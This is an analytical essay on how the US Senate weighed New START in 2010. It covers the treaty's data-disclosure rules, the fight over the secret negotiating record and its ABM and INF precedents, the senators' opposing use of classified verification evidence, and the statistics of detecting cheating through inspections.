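| Information | When the other government receives it | Who may publish it |
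|---|---|---|
| Totals under the three limits | Within 45 days of the treaty taking effect, then every six months | Either government, for both countries |
| Numbers of missiles, launchers and bombers at each base | The same, with most changes reported within five days | Each government for its own forces; for the other's, only by agreement |
| Warheads on each missile at a base | At the start of an inspection | Each government for its own forces; for the other's, only by agreement |
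| Site diagrams | Within 45 days of signature | Nobody, unless both agree |
| Coordinates and unique identifiers | In the first exchange and later notifications | Nobody, unless both agree |

Under this arrangement, each government had sent the other about 100 pages, but the June 2011 fact sheet gave the public only three numbers for each country.

The restrictions on disclosure applied even before the Senate voted. The two governments had agreed to follow paragraphs 1 to 6 of Article VII provisionally from signature, so the United States could not have published Russia's site diagrams to help the treaty's supporters or opponents. They left out paragraph 7, which allows the totals to be released, but this made little difference in 2010 because there were no totals to publish.

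On its ordinary meaning, Article VII does not limit what the President may show Congress. All its restrictions concern release "to the public", and a senator reading a document in the Office of Senate Security is not the public. The State Department's explanation of the article uses the same phrase and does not mention Congress. The negotiators could have restricted the data to officials responsible for carrying out the treaty, but they did not. The President therefore probably needed no permission from Moscow to show senators everything, though no official interpretation on the public record confirms this reading.

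The article could still make officials cautious. If a senator read the coordinates of a Russian missile base into the record during a floor speech, the Speech or Debate Clause would protect the senator from prosecution, but the coordinates would be public, and Russia could fairly complain that the United States had broken paragraph 6. An administration worried about this might brief a few committee members without handing over the pages. That would be a judgment about risk, not a treaty requirement.

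It is an open question which members of Congress or aides read the full exchanges after 2011. Article VII leaves access to each government, and the Senate's own rules settle only part of the matter. Any senator may read a classified document once it is in the Office of Senate Security, but the executive branch decides whether to send it there. For a hundred pages of tables, access for staff may matter more than access for senators. An aide with the right clearance could compare each update with the last, which few senators would have time to do themselves. Senators could learn how officials interpreted the data from the annual reports that the Senate required as a condition of its consent, but they would also need the Russian figures to check whether the officials were right.

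## The dispute over the secret negotiating record

The record of how the two governments had negotiated New START existed when the Senate voted on the treaty, though Russia's treaty data did not yet exist. Republican senators began asking for the negotiating record in May 2010. The Obama administration gave them a summary of the part about missile defense and withheld the rest.

### What a negotiating record contains

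Reif (2010), in *Sharing New START's Negotiating Record Is Unwarranted*, says the negotiating record consists mainly of statements from the formal sessions, draft treaty texts, and memoranda of conversations between the two delegations. Reif worked for an arms control group and opposed releasing the record.

Most of the pages in a negotiating record are usually memoranda of conversation. In February 1988 a senator who served on the Republican leader's task force for an earlier arms treaty described them in The New York Review of Books. Nobody tapes the talks. In most cases an American negotiator writes down what both sides said from memory, hours or days later, and the other delegation never sees the result. The record also includes drafts that one side handed to the other, which are exact but make up a very small part of it.

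### Two accounts of missile defense

New START limits offensive weapons, but senators mostly wanted the record because of missile defense. Article V of the treaty bars each side from putting missile defense interceptors into launchers for long-range missiles, or vice versa. The preamble recognizes an "interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms that will become more important as arsenals shrink. The day before the signing, Russia also issued its own statement, suggesting that it might withdraw if a build-up of American missile defenses threatened its nuclear forces.

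Russian and American officials described the treaty's effect on missile defense differently. Sergey Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, said on April 6 that the treaty's link to missile defense was "legally binding". Hillary Clinton said the treaty did not restrict the missile defenses the United States planned to build. Holmes (2010), in *New START negotiations*, compared her words with a State Department fact sheet from about two weeks later, which said only that the treaty did not stop the United States from deploying "the most effective missile defenses possible". Holmes, a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, thought the department was hedging. The wording is thin evidence of that, and a written answer to the committee on May 17, *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Request for Information* (2010), used the same phrase and added that the treaty brought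 no "additional cost or inconvenience".

Much of what Lavrov and Clinton said is compatible, since a treaty can let the United States build any interceptors it likes and let Russia withdraw when it feels threatened. They disagreed about whether the link was "legally binding". If Lavrov meant Russia's right to withdraw, he was describing a public exit clause. If he meant that American officials had accepted a limit, the limit was not in the text, and senators would need to know what those officials had said in private.

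Two Pentagon officials told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they had briefed the Russians on all four phases of the American plan for missile defense in Europe, and that the Russians had expressed understanding that it would not threaten their deterrent. Holmes cited reports that the negotiators had gone further and said that the United States did not intend to put strategic missile defenses in Europe. Reif traced a similar claim to an unnamed senior Russian official, who could not quote any clear promise by Obama or Clinton.

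### Requests and refusals in 2010

During the talks, the Foreign Relations and Armed Services committees and the National Security Working Group, a bipartisan group of senators that follows arms control, received closed briefings on June 18, August 5, October 8, November 4 and December 3, 2009. Gottemoeller, the chief negotiator, was among the officials who briefed them. The Foreign Relations Committee's report lists no briefing in the last months of bargaining, between December 3 and the signing in April 2010.

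On May 6, 2010, six Republican senators asked Obama for the negotiating record in a letter. Reif points out that this was a week before Obama submitted the treaty, and takes the timing as a sign that they wanted to cause delay. Some of them may have, but Lavrov had made his claim a month earlier, so senators already had a question that the official explanation might not answer.

Gottemoeller answered publicly for the administration on June 15, telling the Foreign Relations Committee that there had been no "backroom deals" on missile defense or anything else, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Denies Secret Russian Deal on New START*. Jim DeMint, a South Carolina Republican and one of the treaty's firmest opponents, said he would keep pressing for a transcript of the talks before the Senate voted. As far as is known, there was no transcript, only the two sides' notes.

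In a letter of July 28, 2010, Senate Republicans told Kerry that they still had not been able to review the full negotiating record. They asked for the access they said senators had been given for four earlier treaties. The Moscow Times reported in *U.S. Concerns Could Stall New START* (2010) that Republicans pressed for the record again the next day at an Armed Services Committee hearing. John McCain complained that the administration had first promised a treaty with no references to missile defense, and that one section now contained a "clear, legally binding limitation". Gottemoeller repeated at the hearing what she had told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June, that there were no secret deals and that everything the two sides had agreed to was in the documents the Senate received on May 13.

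Before the committee's vote in mid-September, Kerry wrote to its members that the executive branch had now provided "a thorough summary" of the negotiating record on missile defense. Inside Defense published his list of the other documents that senators had received.

| Date in 2010 | What the Senate received | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| May 13 | Treaty, protocol and annexes, with an analysis of every provision | Both governments; the administration wrote the analysis |
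| May 13 | Plan for maintaining and modernizing the US nuclear weapons complex | The administration |
| June 30 | National Intelligence Estimate on monitoring | US intelligence agencies |
| July 2 | Report on compliance with arms control agreements, including Russia's with START | State Department |
| July 12 | Report on whether the treaty could be verified | State Department |
| The month before Kerry's letter | Answers to hundreds of senators' written questions | The executive branch |
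| Not given | Summary of the negotiating record on missile defense | The executive branch |

The date Kerry gave for the compliance report is more than a week earlier than the one in *The Washington Times*, so the Republicans may have had slightly more time with it than the newspaper's account implies.

The summary is classified, and its length, who wrote it, and whether it quoted the memoranda or only described them are not publicly known. Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, was not satisfied with it and said concerns about the treaty would remain until senators saw the negotiating record itself. The five Republicans who wrote the committee's minority views found it "perplexing" that the administration would not share the record if it was as harmless as officials said.

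Two other Republicans, Bob Corker and Johnny Isakson, voted for the treaty in committee on September 16 without having received the full record, though both had signed the June 29 letter complaining of missing documents. Reif credited their support partly to Kerry's decision to delay the vote for six weeks so that members could study the documents they had. It is unknown whether the summary changed anyone's mind.

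### Talks outside the treaty

Gottemoeller's denial covered deals made "in connection with the New START Treaty". American and Russian officials were also discussing missile defense in a separate working group, led by Ellen Tauscher, an under secretary of state, and Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister. The Washington Times had reported in June that the Americans had given the Russians a draft agreement in that group. Clinton told senators days later that there was no secret deal and no plan to limit missile defenses, but she did not say whether the draft existed.

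On October 18 six Republicans, led by Jeff Sessions of Alabama, asked Clinton for the documents and transcripts of these talks. They argued that under a 1961 arms control law the administration could not agree to limit missile defenses without following the rules for treaties, and suggested that a refusal could affect the debate on New START. The department's spokesman replied that "we are not pursuing a missile defense agreement with Russia". He said the two governments were only preparing a classified joint assessment of missile threats.

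In early December the State Department published a fact sheet about its talks with Russia on a Ballistic Missile Defense Cooperation Agreement. Dodge and Graham (2010), who worked at the Heritage Foundation, quote it in *Another Shoe Drops on New START* as saying that the agreement would not "constrain or limit" either side's missile defenses in any way. The fact sheet described the talks as a narrower version of those begun by the Bush administration. Dodge and Graham also wrote that officials had given the senators only "summary" documents in response to their request.

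The fact sheet supports the administration's main claim, that it was not bargaining away missile defenses. It also makes the October reply look misleading at best. The spokesman may have been denying only an agreement to limit defenses, but a senator who took his words at face value would have thought that no agreement of any kind was under discussion. This is a reason for caution in relying on official summaries.

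The dispute continued after the vote. On June 6, 2011, four months after the treaty took effect, Kyl told the Senate that the administration had never been willing to share the negotiating record. He added that no senator or aide had seen the missile defense document that the administration had shared with Russia. In April, 39 senators had asked for the materials the administration had given, or was about to give, the Russian government. "We still await these materials," Kyl said.

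Kyl thought events had proved him right. That May, President Medvedev had threatened to build up Russia's nuclear forces if the two sides did not agree on missile defense, and had repeated a warning that Russia might then leave New START. But Russia had said publicly before the signing that it might withdraw over missile defense, so the threat does not show that anyone made Moscow a secret promise. Kyl's complaint about the cooperation papers is stronger, because the administration could not say it was keeping a document secret from Russia if Russia already had it.

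### The records of 1972 and 1987

According to Holmes, Clinton had testified that a Senate request for the negotiating record would be unprecedented. In fact, the Senate had obtained the records of two earlier treaties, although in unusual circumstances.

The older of the two was the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which barred nationwide defenses against nuclear missiles. In 1983 President Reagan proposed building such a defense, which became known as "Star Wars". In October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty did not prohibit developing and testing defenses that used new technologies. For thirteen years, administrations had told the Senate that it did. Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, defended the change with evidence from the classified negotiating record, which the Senate had not seen when it consented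 to the treaty.

*The Treaty Power*, a 1989 law review article by Joseph Biden, then a senator, and John Ritch, of the Foreign Relations Committee staff, describes what followed from the perspective of those who opposed the new reading. Two Democrats on Armed Services, Sam Nunn of Georgia and Carl Levin of Michigan, insisted on seeing the record. The Senate received hundreds of pages and kept them in a special room in the Capitol. In the spring of 1987 Nunn published a detailed study concluding that the record did not support Sofaer. Congress then passed an amendment by Levin and Nunn that blocked the tests that only the new reading would have allowed.

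The Senate used the record to check a claim by the executive branch and acted on what it found, but it did not agree on what the papers showed. Biden and Ritch thought Nunn's evidence was overwhelming, while Holmes wrote in 2010 that Democrats had hoped the record would disprove the administration's case and that "it didn't". The senator who wrote in *The New York Review of Books* thought the exercise had resolved nothing. Biden and Ritch conceded that few senators or officials had mastered the papers, and that some had opinions about the record without being well informed.

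It was also unclear what the record included. In March 1987 Sofaer testified that documents were still turning up in boxes from storage, seventeen months after the administration had announced its new interpretation. (Reif dates this to seventeen months after the Senate gained access in 1987, but that is probably a mistake.) Biden and Ritch concluded that there is "no such thing as a negotiating record", because nobody has agreed on what belongs in one.

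The second case was the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. That September, when the talks were nearly finished, Nunn wrote to Reagan that the Senate would not approve the treaty unless it could review the six-year negotiating record, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Threatens to Stall New Arms Pact*. He would drop the demand if the administration gave up its legal theory about the ABM Treaty. He thought that if a President could change a treaty's meaning by citing secret papers, senators had to read those papers before they voted.

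The administration gave the Senate the INF negotiating record. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) called it "a massive and tediously time-consuming compilation" and was skeptical that senators had gained anything from it.

The Senate consented to the INF Treaty in May 1988 on a condition that Biden had drafted, instead of relying on the papers. The condition requires the United States to interpret the treaty as the President and the Senate both understood it when the Senate consented. That shared understanding comes first from the text and the resolution, and then from the executive branch's authoritative statements to the Senate about what the text means. If officials tell senators that a treaty allows something, a later President cannot use an old memorandum to argue that it doesn't. The New START resolution affirmed the same principles in a declaration.

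According to Reif, the Foreign Relations Committee concluded in its 1988 report that, because of the condition, senators had not needed to examine the INF record at all. It said that expecting access for every important treaty would "inhibit candor during future negotiations" and encourage negotiators on both sides to posture. The committee thought the Senate should consult a record only on provisions "which may appear ambiguous or about which questions may arise".

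Both sides in 2010 could therefore cite the precedents. Republicans were right that senators had read negotiating records before, at least for the ABM and INF treaties. (Their July letter also mentions START and the nuclear test ban treaty, without details.) The administration was also right that the Senate had warned against making this a habit. Reif argues that New START fails the 1988 test because nothing in it is ambiguous about missile defense. But the committee's words also cover provisions "about which questions may arise", and by summer 2010 senators had many questions about the preamble. On a fair reading, the standard allowed them to see the part of the record on missile defense, and probably not much else.

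The politicians' roles had also changed. Biden was now Vice President in the administration that was withholding the record, and Levin, who had forced the release of the ABM papers, chaired Armed Services. They had a reasonable defense against a charge of hypocrisy, because in 1985 the executive branch had used a secret record to overturn what it had told the Senate, while in 2010 officials were asking senators to rely on the text and public testimony.

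### Should senators have seen it?

The argument for disclosure starts from the Constitution. The Foreign Relations Committee wrote in 1988 that "the Senate cannot consent to that which it did not understand", and senators cannot be sure what they are approving if the two governments give different accounts of a treaty. Holmes also worried that an assurance made during negotiations could make missile defenses harder to build, even if it had no legal force. Suppose an American negotiator had told the Russians that the United States would never put certain interceptors in Europe. If Iran built long-range missiles years later and the United States wanted those interceptors, Russia could accuse it of breaking its word. American opponents of missile defense would then argue that building the interceptors endangered arms control.

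Reif replies that the record is an American document and cannot show what the Russians understood. Lavrov's public statements are better evidence of Russia's view, but Reif's reply is weaker against Holmes, who wanted to know what the Americans had said. The Americans' own notes would be the natural place to look for that, even allowing for faulty memories and a wish to look good.

A better objection is that negotiators try out positions that they later drop. A senator who found an early American offer in a memorandum could treat it as a concession, even if it never made it into the final treaty. The Senate would then debate what someone said in Geneva in the autumn of 2009 instead of the binding text. Opponents could also raise one memorandum after another until time ran out, especially if the record ran to the tens of thousands of pages that the senator in *The New York Review of Books*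 expected for the INF Treaty. Democrats had good reason to worry about delay in 2010 because they would hold fewer seats in the new Senate.

Disclosure could also make negotiators less frank. Gottemoeller warned of a "chilling effect" on future diplomacy. Officials who expect hostile senators to read their notes will probably write blander ones, leaving their own government with a poorer record. Foreign diplomats may also stop floating compromises that they could not defend at home. The size of these effects is hard to judge. The Soviet Union signed START in 1991, three years after the Senate saw the INF papers, so disclosure did not end serious negotiation, but this does not show whether the talks became less frank.

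The administration's opponents also treated the refusal itself as suspicious, as the Heritage Foundation's *Obama's Odd Arms-Control Secrecy* did in June 2010. But a government that wanted to keep its talks confidential would refuse whether or not it had something to hide, so the refusal is weak evidence of a secret deal.

### How much a summary could settle

The summary on missile defense was a compromise between these positions, but the people who wrote it wanted the treaty approved. A senator who feared that negotiators had made an embarrassing promise could not rule it out by reading the summary, because the writers could have omitted it. Even honest officials might omit a remark that they considered unimportant but that Russia might later cite.

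Still, the summary was more reliable than a press release. Under the 1988 principle, the executive branch's authoritative statements to the Senate about a treaty's meaning bind the United States. A clear statement that the treaty did not limit missile defense would therefore have protected a later President at home. Officials also had reasons not to lie, since the next administration would inherit the full record and the Russians had their own notes. Senators could therefore give a fair amount of weight to a flat denial, but less to the officials' judgment about which conversations mattered.

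The summary could not settle what would happen if Russia disagreed. Biden's condition binds only the United States, so Russia could still claim that American officials had told its diplomats something different from what they told the Senate. At a hearing on the ABM dispute, Nunn admitted that it would be "a first-class royal mess" if a record showed that the executive branch had misled the Senate. The Foreign Relations Committee said in 1988 that the United States could then try to negotiate and, if that failed, withdraw from the treaty.

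A narrower release would have answered more of the senators' questions. The senator who opposed opening the INF record in 1988 made an exception for the drafts that each side had given the other. These drafts contain the exact wording proposed, both governments have already seen them, and they show what each side asked for and failed to get. If Russia had proposed a binding limit on missile defenses in 2009 and the United States had struck it out, a few pages of drafts would have shown that better than any summary. One senator from each party could also have checked the summary against the memoranda. This would have reduced the negotiators' privacy, but much less than opening the whole record, and Kyl and DeMint would not have had to rely on the administration's word alone.

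## How senators argued in public from classified evidence

Dianne Feinstein and Christopher Bond, who led the Intelligence Committee together, drew opposite conclusions from the same classified evidence on New START. Both had reviewed the intelligence on how well the United States could monitor Russia and had heard from the officials who produced it. Each had also written a classified letter that any senator could read. Bond told the Senate on November 18, 2010, that he opposed the treaty, and Feinstein said on December 15 that she strongly supported it.

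Bond said he had at first been inclined to vote for the treaty but turned against it because of "what I have learned from classified intelligence information". He urged his colleagues to read his letter and offered the public a shorter, unclassified version of his reasons. Four days later, The Washington Times (2010) called the speech "little-noticed", but the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, relied on it in the final debate.

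The State Department issued a rebuttal to Bond, and the Federation of American Scientists, a nongovernmental group, published its own, *Responding to Senator Bond on New START*. Feinstein's speech answered some of his points without naming him. Richard Lugar, the senior Republican on Foreign Relations and a supporter of the treaty, addressed others on December 20.

### Who would have to cut

Bond complained that the treaty would force the United States to cut its forces while Russia, already below the limits, could add to its own. The Federation replied that the old counting rules overstated American forces, so the United States would make almost no real cuts, and that Russia would have to cut its warheads significantly.

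Nobody could settle this from published numbers in November 2010, because neither government had yet declared its forces under the new rules. The totals published in June 2011 mostly support Bond. Russia was 13 warheads below the limit, and 179 below the limit on deployed missiles and bombers. The Federation was therefore wrong about Russian warheads, though 13 more would have made little practical difference. Almost all of Russia's room to grow was in missiles and bombers.

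Feinstein accepted that Russia was under or close to the limits, and used this to argue that the treaty was safe. Russian forces had been shrinking for ten years, she said, so a sudden secret build-up would reverse a long trend.

### The fear of breakout

Bond worried most that Russia could prepare a rapid build-up without breaking any rule. In his example, Russia deploys missiles with one warhead each but tests the same type with six, so that its engineers know the heavier load works. It then stores the other five warheads near each missile. New START does not limit stored warheads or spare missiles, so all of this would be legal until Russia loaded the extra warheads. Bond said the build-up could come "perhaps without adequate warning to the United States".

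The Federation answered that the 1991 START treaty had not limited most spare missiles either. It limited launchers for silo-based and submarine-launched missiles, and limited the missiles themselves only for certain mobile types. The Federation added that the United States would win a race to reload, because it was meeting the new warhead limit partly by taking warheads off its submarine missiles and would have many empty places to fill. Russia, with fewer missiles, would already be using more of its capacity, which gives it good reason not to start such a race.

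Feinstein added that a Russian government that wanted more weapons could withdraw from the treaty, as President Bush had withdrawn from the ABM Treaty, instead of cheating and risking discovery. She was confident that American forces could deter Russia even after a breakout.

These answers address why Russia would not want to break out, but Bond had asked how much warning the United States would get if it did. The Federation wrote that Russia could not do it undetected, but supported this only by saying that satellites would see warheads being loaded quickly. The time such loading would take and how soon analysts would notice are the kind of details that Bond said were classified.

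Missile test data also bear on breakout. START required the two sides to exchange telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends during a test flight, and analysts used it to work out how many warheads the missile could carry. Under New START they exchange data from up to five tests a year, if both agree. Feinstein argued that the United States no longer needed this data to check compliance, since inspectors would count the warheads actually on a missile. She was right about compliance, but Bond's example depended on how many warheads a missile could carry, and telemetry was one way to find out.

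### A precise proxy or an uncertain count

Bond preferred START's method of counting warheads by missile type because it let the United States check the warhead limit by satellite. He pointed out that Russia had obstructed warhead inspections on some missiles under START, and that this had done little harm only because satellites could do most of the checking. Under New START, the United States would "rely primarily" on the kind of inspection Russia had obstructed.

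The Federation thought START's total was precise but not very informative. START used launchers to estimate missiles and missiles to estimate warheads, so its total might differ from the real number of warheads by a third. The Federation argued that most nuclear planners would rather have a direct count. A sensible person could prefer either an exact measure of something related to warheads or a less certain measure of the warheads themselves.

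Neither Feinstein nor the Federation had an answer to Bond's point about obstruction. He cited State Department compliance reports, which he said showed Russian violations of START, the chemical and biological weapons conventions, the treaty on conventional forces in Europe and the Open Skies Treaty. If Russian crews covered the front of a missile again, that would weaken New START's warhead limit more than it had weakened START's. Inspectors could object and the governments could argue about it, but the United States would have no counting rule to fall back on.

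Supporters of the treaty often pointed out that the Senate had approved the Moscow Treaty of 2002 by 95 votes to 0, though it had no verification measures. Bond replied that the Moscow Treaty had relied on START's inspections, which were still running at the time, and that the United States had already decided to cut to the Moscow Treaty's limits whatever Russia did. Lugar did not dispute the role of START's inspections, but used it to argue against the opponents. In the Congressional Record (2010) for December 20, he recalled asking officials how they would verify the Moscow Treaty and hearing that START would do it. START and its inspections had since expired. He also found it odd that opponents dismissed New START as a relic of the Cold War while regretting the loss of START's Cold War inspections.

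### Better than nothing, but by how much?

Bond and Feinstein were closer than their votes suggest on whether the treaty would improve American knowledge of Russian forces. Bond conceded that monitoring would be better with the treaty than without it, but said the gain could be "insignificant or only modest in some important respects" and that his classified letter explained why. Feinstein said inspections, notifications and regular talks would give the United States information it could not otherwise get, but that she was "unable to go into the specifics". She quoted James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, who had said "We're better off with it" when asked whether, from an intelligence perspective, the country was better off with the treaty or without it.

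The senators' main factual disagreement was therefore about how much better informed the treaty would make the country, and each senator's evidence stayed classified. Clapper's answer does not settle this, because Bond also thought the treaty would make the country somewhat better informed.

Feinstein and Bond were also answering different questions. Feinstein said the agencies could "effectively monitor" Russian activities, while Bond said the United States "cannot reliably verify the treaty's 1,550 limit on deployed warheads". The same estimate could support both statements, because good monitoring does not guarantee verification. The State Department had warned against confusing its assessment of whether the treaty was verifiable with the agencies' confidence in their monitoring, which was only one part of that assessment. It also cited a senior Pentagon official, James Miller, who said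 the United States was well placed to deter cheating and "to minimize the significance should it occur", neither of which depends on catching every violation.

They also compared the treaty with different alternatives. Feinstein compared it with having no treaty. Bond thought a modest agreement to exchange data could give the country the same information without limiting American forces, but he did not say why Russia would accept one. Feinstein overstated her case when she told senators, "If you vote 'no' on this treaty, there will be no monitoring". She had said in the same speech that the agencies would keep collecting information by other methods.

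### What ten inspections a year can find

Bond argued that ten inspections of deployed weapons a year would let the United States sample "2 to 3 percent" of the Russian force. His arithmetic is right, because ten is 2.9 percent of the roughly 350 deployed missiles that Lugar expected Russia to have once the limits applied, and 1.9 percent of the 521 missiles and bombers it declared in 2011. Bond concluded that even if Russia cooperated perfectly, the inspections could not provide conclusive evidence that it was keeping to the limit.

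The Federation called this a mistake in statistics, and reasoned about the odds of detection much as the Foreign Relations Committee had in October. Inspectors do not have to build up a picture of the whole force from ten missiles, because they are only testing whether Russia's declaration is true. If a fraction *f* of missiles secretly carries extra warheads, each random inspection misses the cheating with probability 1 − *f*, and the chance that at least one of *n* independent inspections finds it is:

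1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5 percent of missiles were overloaded, ten inspections would find at least one about 40 percent of the time, and thirty inspections (three years' worth) would do so about 79 percent of the time. The table also shows how many warheads Russia would gain. It is based on a force of 350 missiles and, as in Bond's breakout example, five extra warheads on each overloaded missile.

| Share of missiles overloaded | Number of missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of finding one in 10 inspections | Chance in 30 inspections |
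|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 | 35 | 18% | 45% |
| 5% | about 18 | about 90 | 40% | 79% |
| 10% | 35 | 175 | 65% | 96% |
| 20% | 70 | 350 | 89% | over 99% |

The odds of catching a cheat hardly depend on the size of the whole force. If a tenth of the missiles are overloaded, ten random picks will include at least one overloaded missile 67 percent of the time in a force of 100 and 65 percent of the time in a force of 10,000. The Federation was right that Bond's figure of 2 to 3 percent is almost useless for judging those odds.

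The same correction weakens an argument on the other side. Feinstein and Lugar both defended the drop from START's 28 inspections a year to 18 by saying that Russia now had half as many sites to inspect, 35 instead of 70 by Lugar's count. The chance of finding an overloaded missile depends on how many missiles inspectors check, so having fewer sites does not make up for fewer checks, though it does make each site easier to visit. Feinstein had a better argument in the testimony of Kenneth Myers, who ran the agency that would carry out the inspections. He said that each visit to a base with deployed weapons would combine the main parts of two START inspections.

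The formula overstates the inspectors' chances. Some of the ten annual visits would go to bomber bases, where inspectors learn nothing about missiles. If two did, inspectors would have about a 34 percent chance of finding a 5 percent violation in a year, rather than 40 percent.

The Foreign Relations Committee had acknowledged in its October report, *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, that missiles may also be away when inspectors arrive. If half of the overloaded missiles were always away and all the others were at base, the share that inspectors could find would fall from 5 percent to about 2.6 percent, and the chance of detection over a year would fall from 40 percent to 23 percent. Feinstein explained that Russia is not allowed to move missiles away from a base once inspectors have chosen it. Russia would therefore have to keep the overloaded missiles away routinely, which satellites might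 detect.

The hardest problem is interpreting a mismatch between a declaration and an inspection. Bond said that if inspectors found a missile with more warheads than Russia had declared, this would be suspicious but would not prove that Russia had more than 1,550 warheads in all. He added that "the Russians could always make some excuse". One possible excuse was a clerical error, which the committee had mentioned in October.

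Bond was right that inspections would raise suspicion much sooner than they would prove cheating. Suppose, for illustration, that honest mistakes affect one missile in a hundred. An honest Russia would then have about a 26 percent chance of showing at least one mismatch in thirty inspections, so the United States could hardly treat a single mismatch as cheating. If it waited for three, honest mistakes would reach that number less than 1 percent of the time. But if Russia had overloaded a tenth of its missiles, thirty inspections would turn up three or more mismatches only about 59 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for at least one.

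This matters less if inspections are meant to deter Russia, as the Federation and the committee both thought they could, because deterrence requires much less than proof. A Russian leader who ordered 90 extra warheads would face a four-in-ten chance of discovery in the first year and would run the risk again every year. Exceeding the limit by 6 percent seems not worth that risk, particularly if Russia could legally withdraw from the treaty. Daryl Kimball, who directed the Arms Control Association, made the same point in his reply to Bond in *The Washington Times*, writing that spot checks would "deter any militarily significant cheating".

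Deterrence, however, works only if a government cares about being caught. Bond's evidence that Russia openly obstructed START inspections for years suggests that Moscow was not always much concerned about this. Covering part of a missile is far less serious than hiding ninety warheads, so the precedent is limited. But it shows that the United States had long tolerated a known problem, and a Russian leader might have expected the same again.

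### The closed session

On Sunday, December 19, Harry Reid of Nevada, the Democratic majority leader, told the Senate that "a number of Senators", whom he did not name, wanted to meet in closed session. According to the Congressional Record's *Order of Business* (2010), they would meet at two o'clock the next day in the Capitol's Old Senate Chamber for "as long as necessary". Security staff had already cleared the room.

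Before the closed session, senators from both parties told the public what it would show. McConnell said on Monday morning that senators would meet "to discuss the flawed nature of the verification procedures". John Kerry, who was leading the debate for the Democrats, said the session would show "a lot of reasons" why sending the treaty back for renegotiation would harm American security. According to the Congressional Record, the day's plan was open debate until 1:30, the closed session at two, and then more open debate in the usual chamber.

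The Washington Times (2010) reported that the senators discussed secret assessments of the treaty's verification and other provisions. The public knows little else about the discussion, and does not know who spoke, which documents they discussed or whether Feinstein and Bond confronted each other. Obama and Clinton spent the day telephoning Republicans to ask for their votes, so if any senator decided that Monday, outsiders cannot tell whether a document or a phone call was responsible.

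### Amendments and votes

James Inhofe of Oklahoma, one of the five Republicans who had written the minority views, proposed an amendment to increase the number of inspections, both at bases with deployed weapons and at other sites. In the Congressional Record (2010), a senator who argued for more inspections on December 19 said that cheating matters more as arsenals shrink, and that a violation amounting to 10 percent of the START-era arsenal might be 50 percent of the new one. That figure is a little high, since 10 percent of START's 6,000 warheads is 600, or 39 percent of 1,550, but the senator was right that cheating matters more in a smaller arsenal. The detection formula also supports adding inspections. Doubling the ten annual checks to twenty would raise the chance of finding a 5 percent violation within a year from 40 to 64 percent.

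The amendment's weakness was that it would have changed the treaty itself, so Russia would have had to agree, and Russia would have wanted the same number of extra inspections at American bases. Kerry had also cited the need for Russian agreement when he opposed John McCain's amendment to remove the preamble's language on missile defense, though he insisted that his main objection was that the language had no effect. McConnell answered that if the Senate could not amend a treaty, there was little point in debating one. According to Kerry, the last treaty amendment voted on before that Monday had lost by 60 to 30. Inhofe's amendment failed too, since the treaty took effect with its ten and eight inspections unchanged.

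McConnell's complaint was fair in one respect. The Constitution lets the Senate demand changes to a treaty, but adding one more inspection would have meant reopening an agreement that had taken a year to negotiate, and American inspectors could not enter Russian bases in the meantime. A senator could therefore accept Inhofe's argument in full and still vote against his amendment.

McConnell also said the majority was rushing the treaty to meet an arbitrary deadline. Kerry replied that December 20 was the sixth day of debate, that the Senate had passed the more complicated START treaty in five days, and that Lugar had asked for 13 separate delays to give Republicans time to address their concerns about modernizing nuclear weapons. Committees and other groups of senators had held more than 21 hearings and meetings on the treaty in six months.

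On December 21 the U.S. Senate voted 67 to 28 to end debate. Ending debate required only 60 votes, but the treaty itself would need 67 if all 100 senators voted, so the result suggested that it would pass. The next day the Senate gave its consent by 71 to 26. The Congressional Record (2010) lists Bond, Sam Brownback of Kansas and Jim Bunning of Kentucky as absent. With 97 senators voting, the treaty needed 65 votes, six fewer than it received. At least 13 of the 71 votes in favor came from Republicans, since the Democrats and their independent allies held only 58 seats.

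### What secrecy did to the argument

Secrecy affected less of the debate than the talk of classified letters suggests. Bond himself said that his key points were not classified, and anyone could check the inspection arithmetic, the counting rules and the absence of limits on spare missiles. But the public had to take senators' word on how much the treaty would add to American knowledge and how much warning the United States would have of a breakout.

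Feinstein and Bond each told colleagues to read their letters and the underlying reports in the Senate's secure office. Other senators could therefore check the claims, and either speaker risked embarrassment if the papers did not support what they had said on the floor. Everyone else heard two well-informed people from opposite parties make opposite claims, and the natural response was to believe the senator from one's own party.

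Many senators may have done much the same. When McConnell argued against the treaty's verification regime, he quoted Bond's conclusion, said that Bond's classified assessment was available to all senators and added that he agreed with it, but he did not say that he had read it. Kerry quoted Gates, who had written that his department's analysis of the intelligence estimate "confirms the treaty's verification regime is effective". Each side's leader was relying on someone else's summary of evidence that he could not show in open debate.

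Selective leaks filled some of the gap. The *Washington Times* story of November 18 about spy satellites, which Feinstein quoted on the Senate floor, also said that the extra satellites over Russia could otherwise support troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. The next day, the Ploughshares Fund's *New START's Importance for the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2010), a news digest by a foundation that backs arms control, led with the story. Feinstein could quote a newspaper even though she could not have disclosed what the agencies had told her committee, and her listeners could assume that the chairman of the Intelligence Committee would not repeat a report she knew to be false.

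On November 22 the same newspaper published a leak that helped the other side. Unnamed sources familiar with the intelligence estimate said it called for more investment in satellites to check on Russia *under* the treaty. Both reports could be true, since the treaty might reduce the need for satellites without removing it. A reader who saw only one would have got a one-sided picture, and officials who knew the whole estimate could not correct it without disclosing more. Kimball replied that agencies always want more resources and that the second leak did not affect the "bottom line finding" that the treaty was effectively verifiable. But that finding was the administration's own verdict, which the State Department had said people should not confuse with the agencies' confidence in their monitoring.

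No public count appears to exist of how many senators read the papers, and Feinstein, Bond and Kerry did not give one in these speeches. Kerry said that 60 senators had "met and considered" the treaty through the Foreign Relations, Armed Services and Intelligence committees and a bipartisan working group on arms control, but that figure counts members, who had not necessarily read any particular document. Feinstein was still urging colleagues to read the estimate a week before the final vote, which suggests that she thought some had not.

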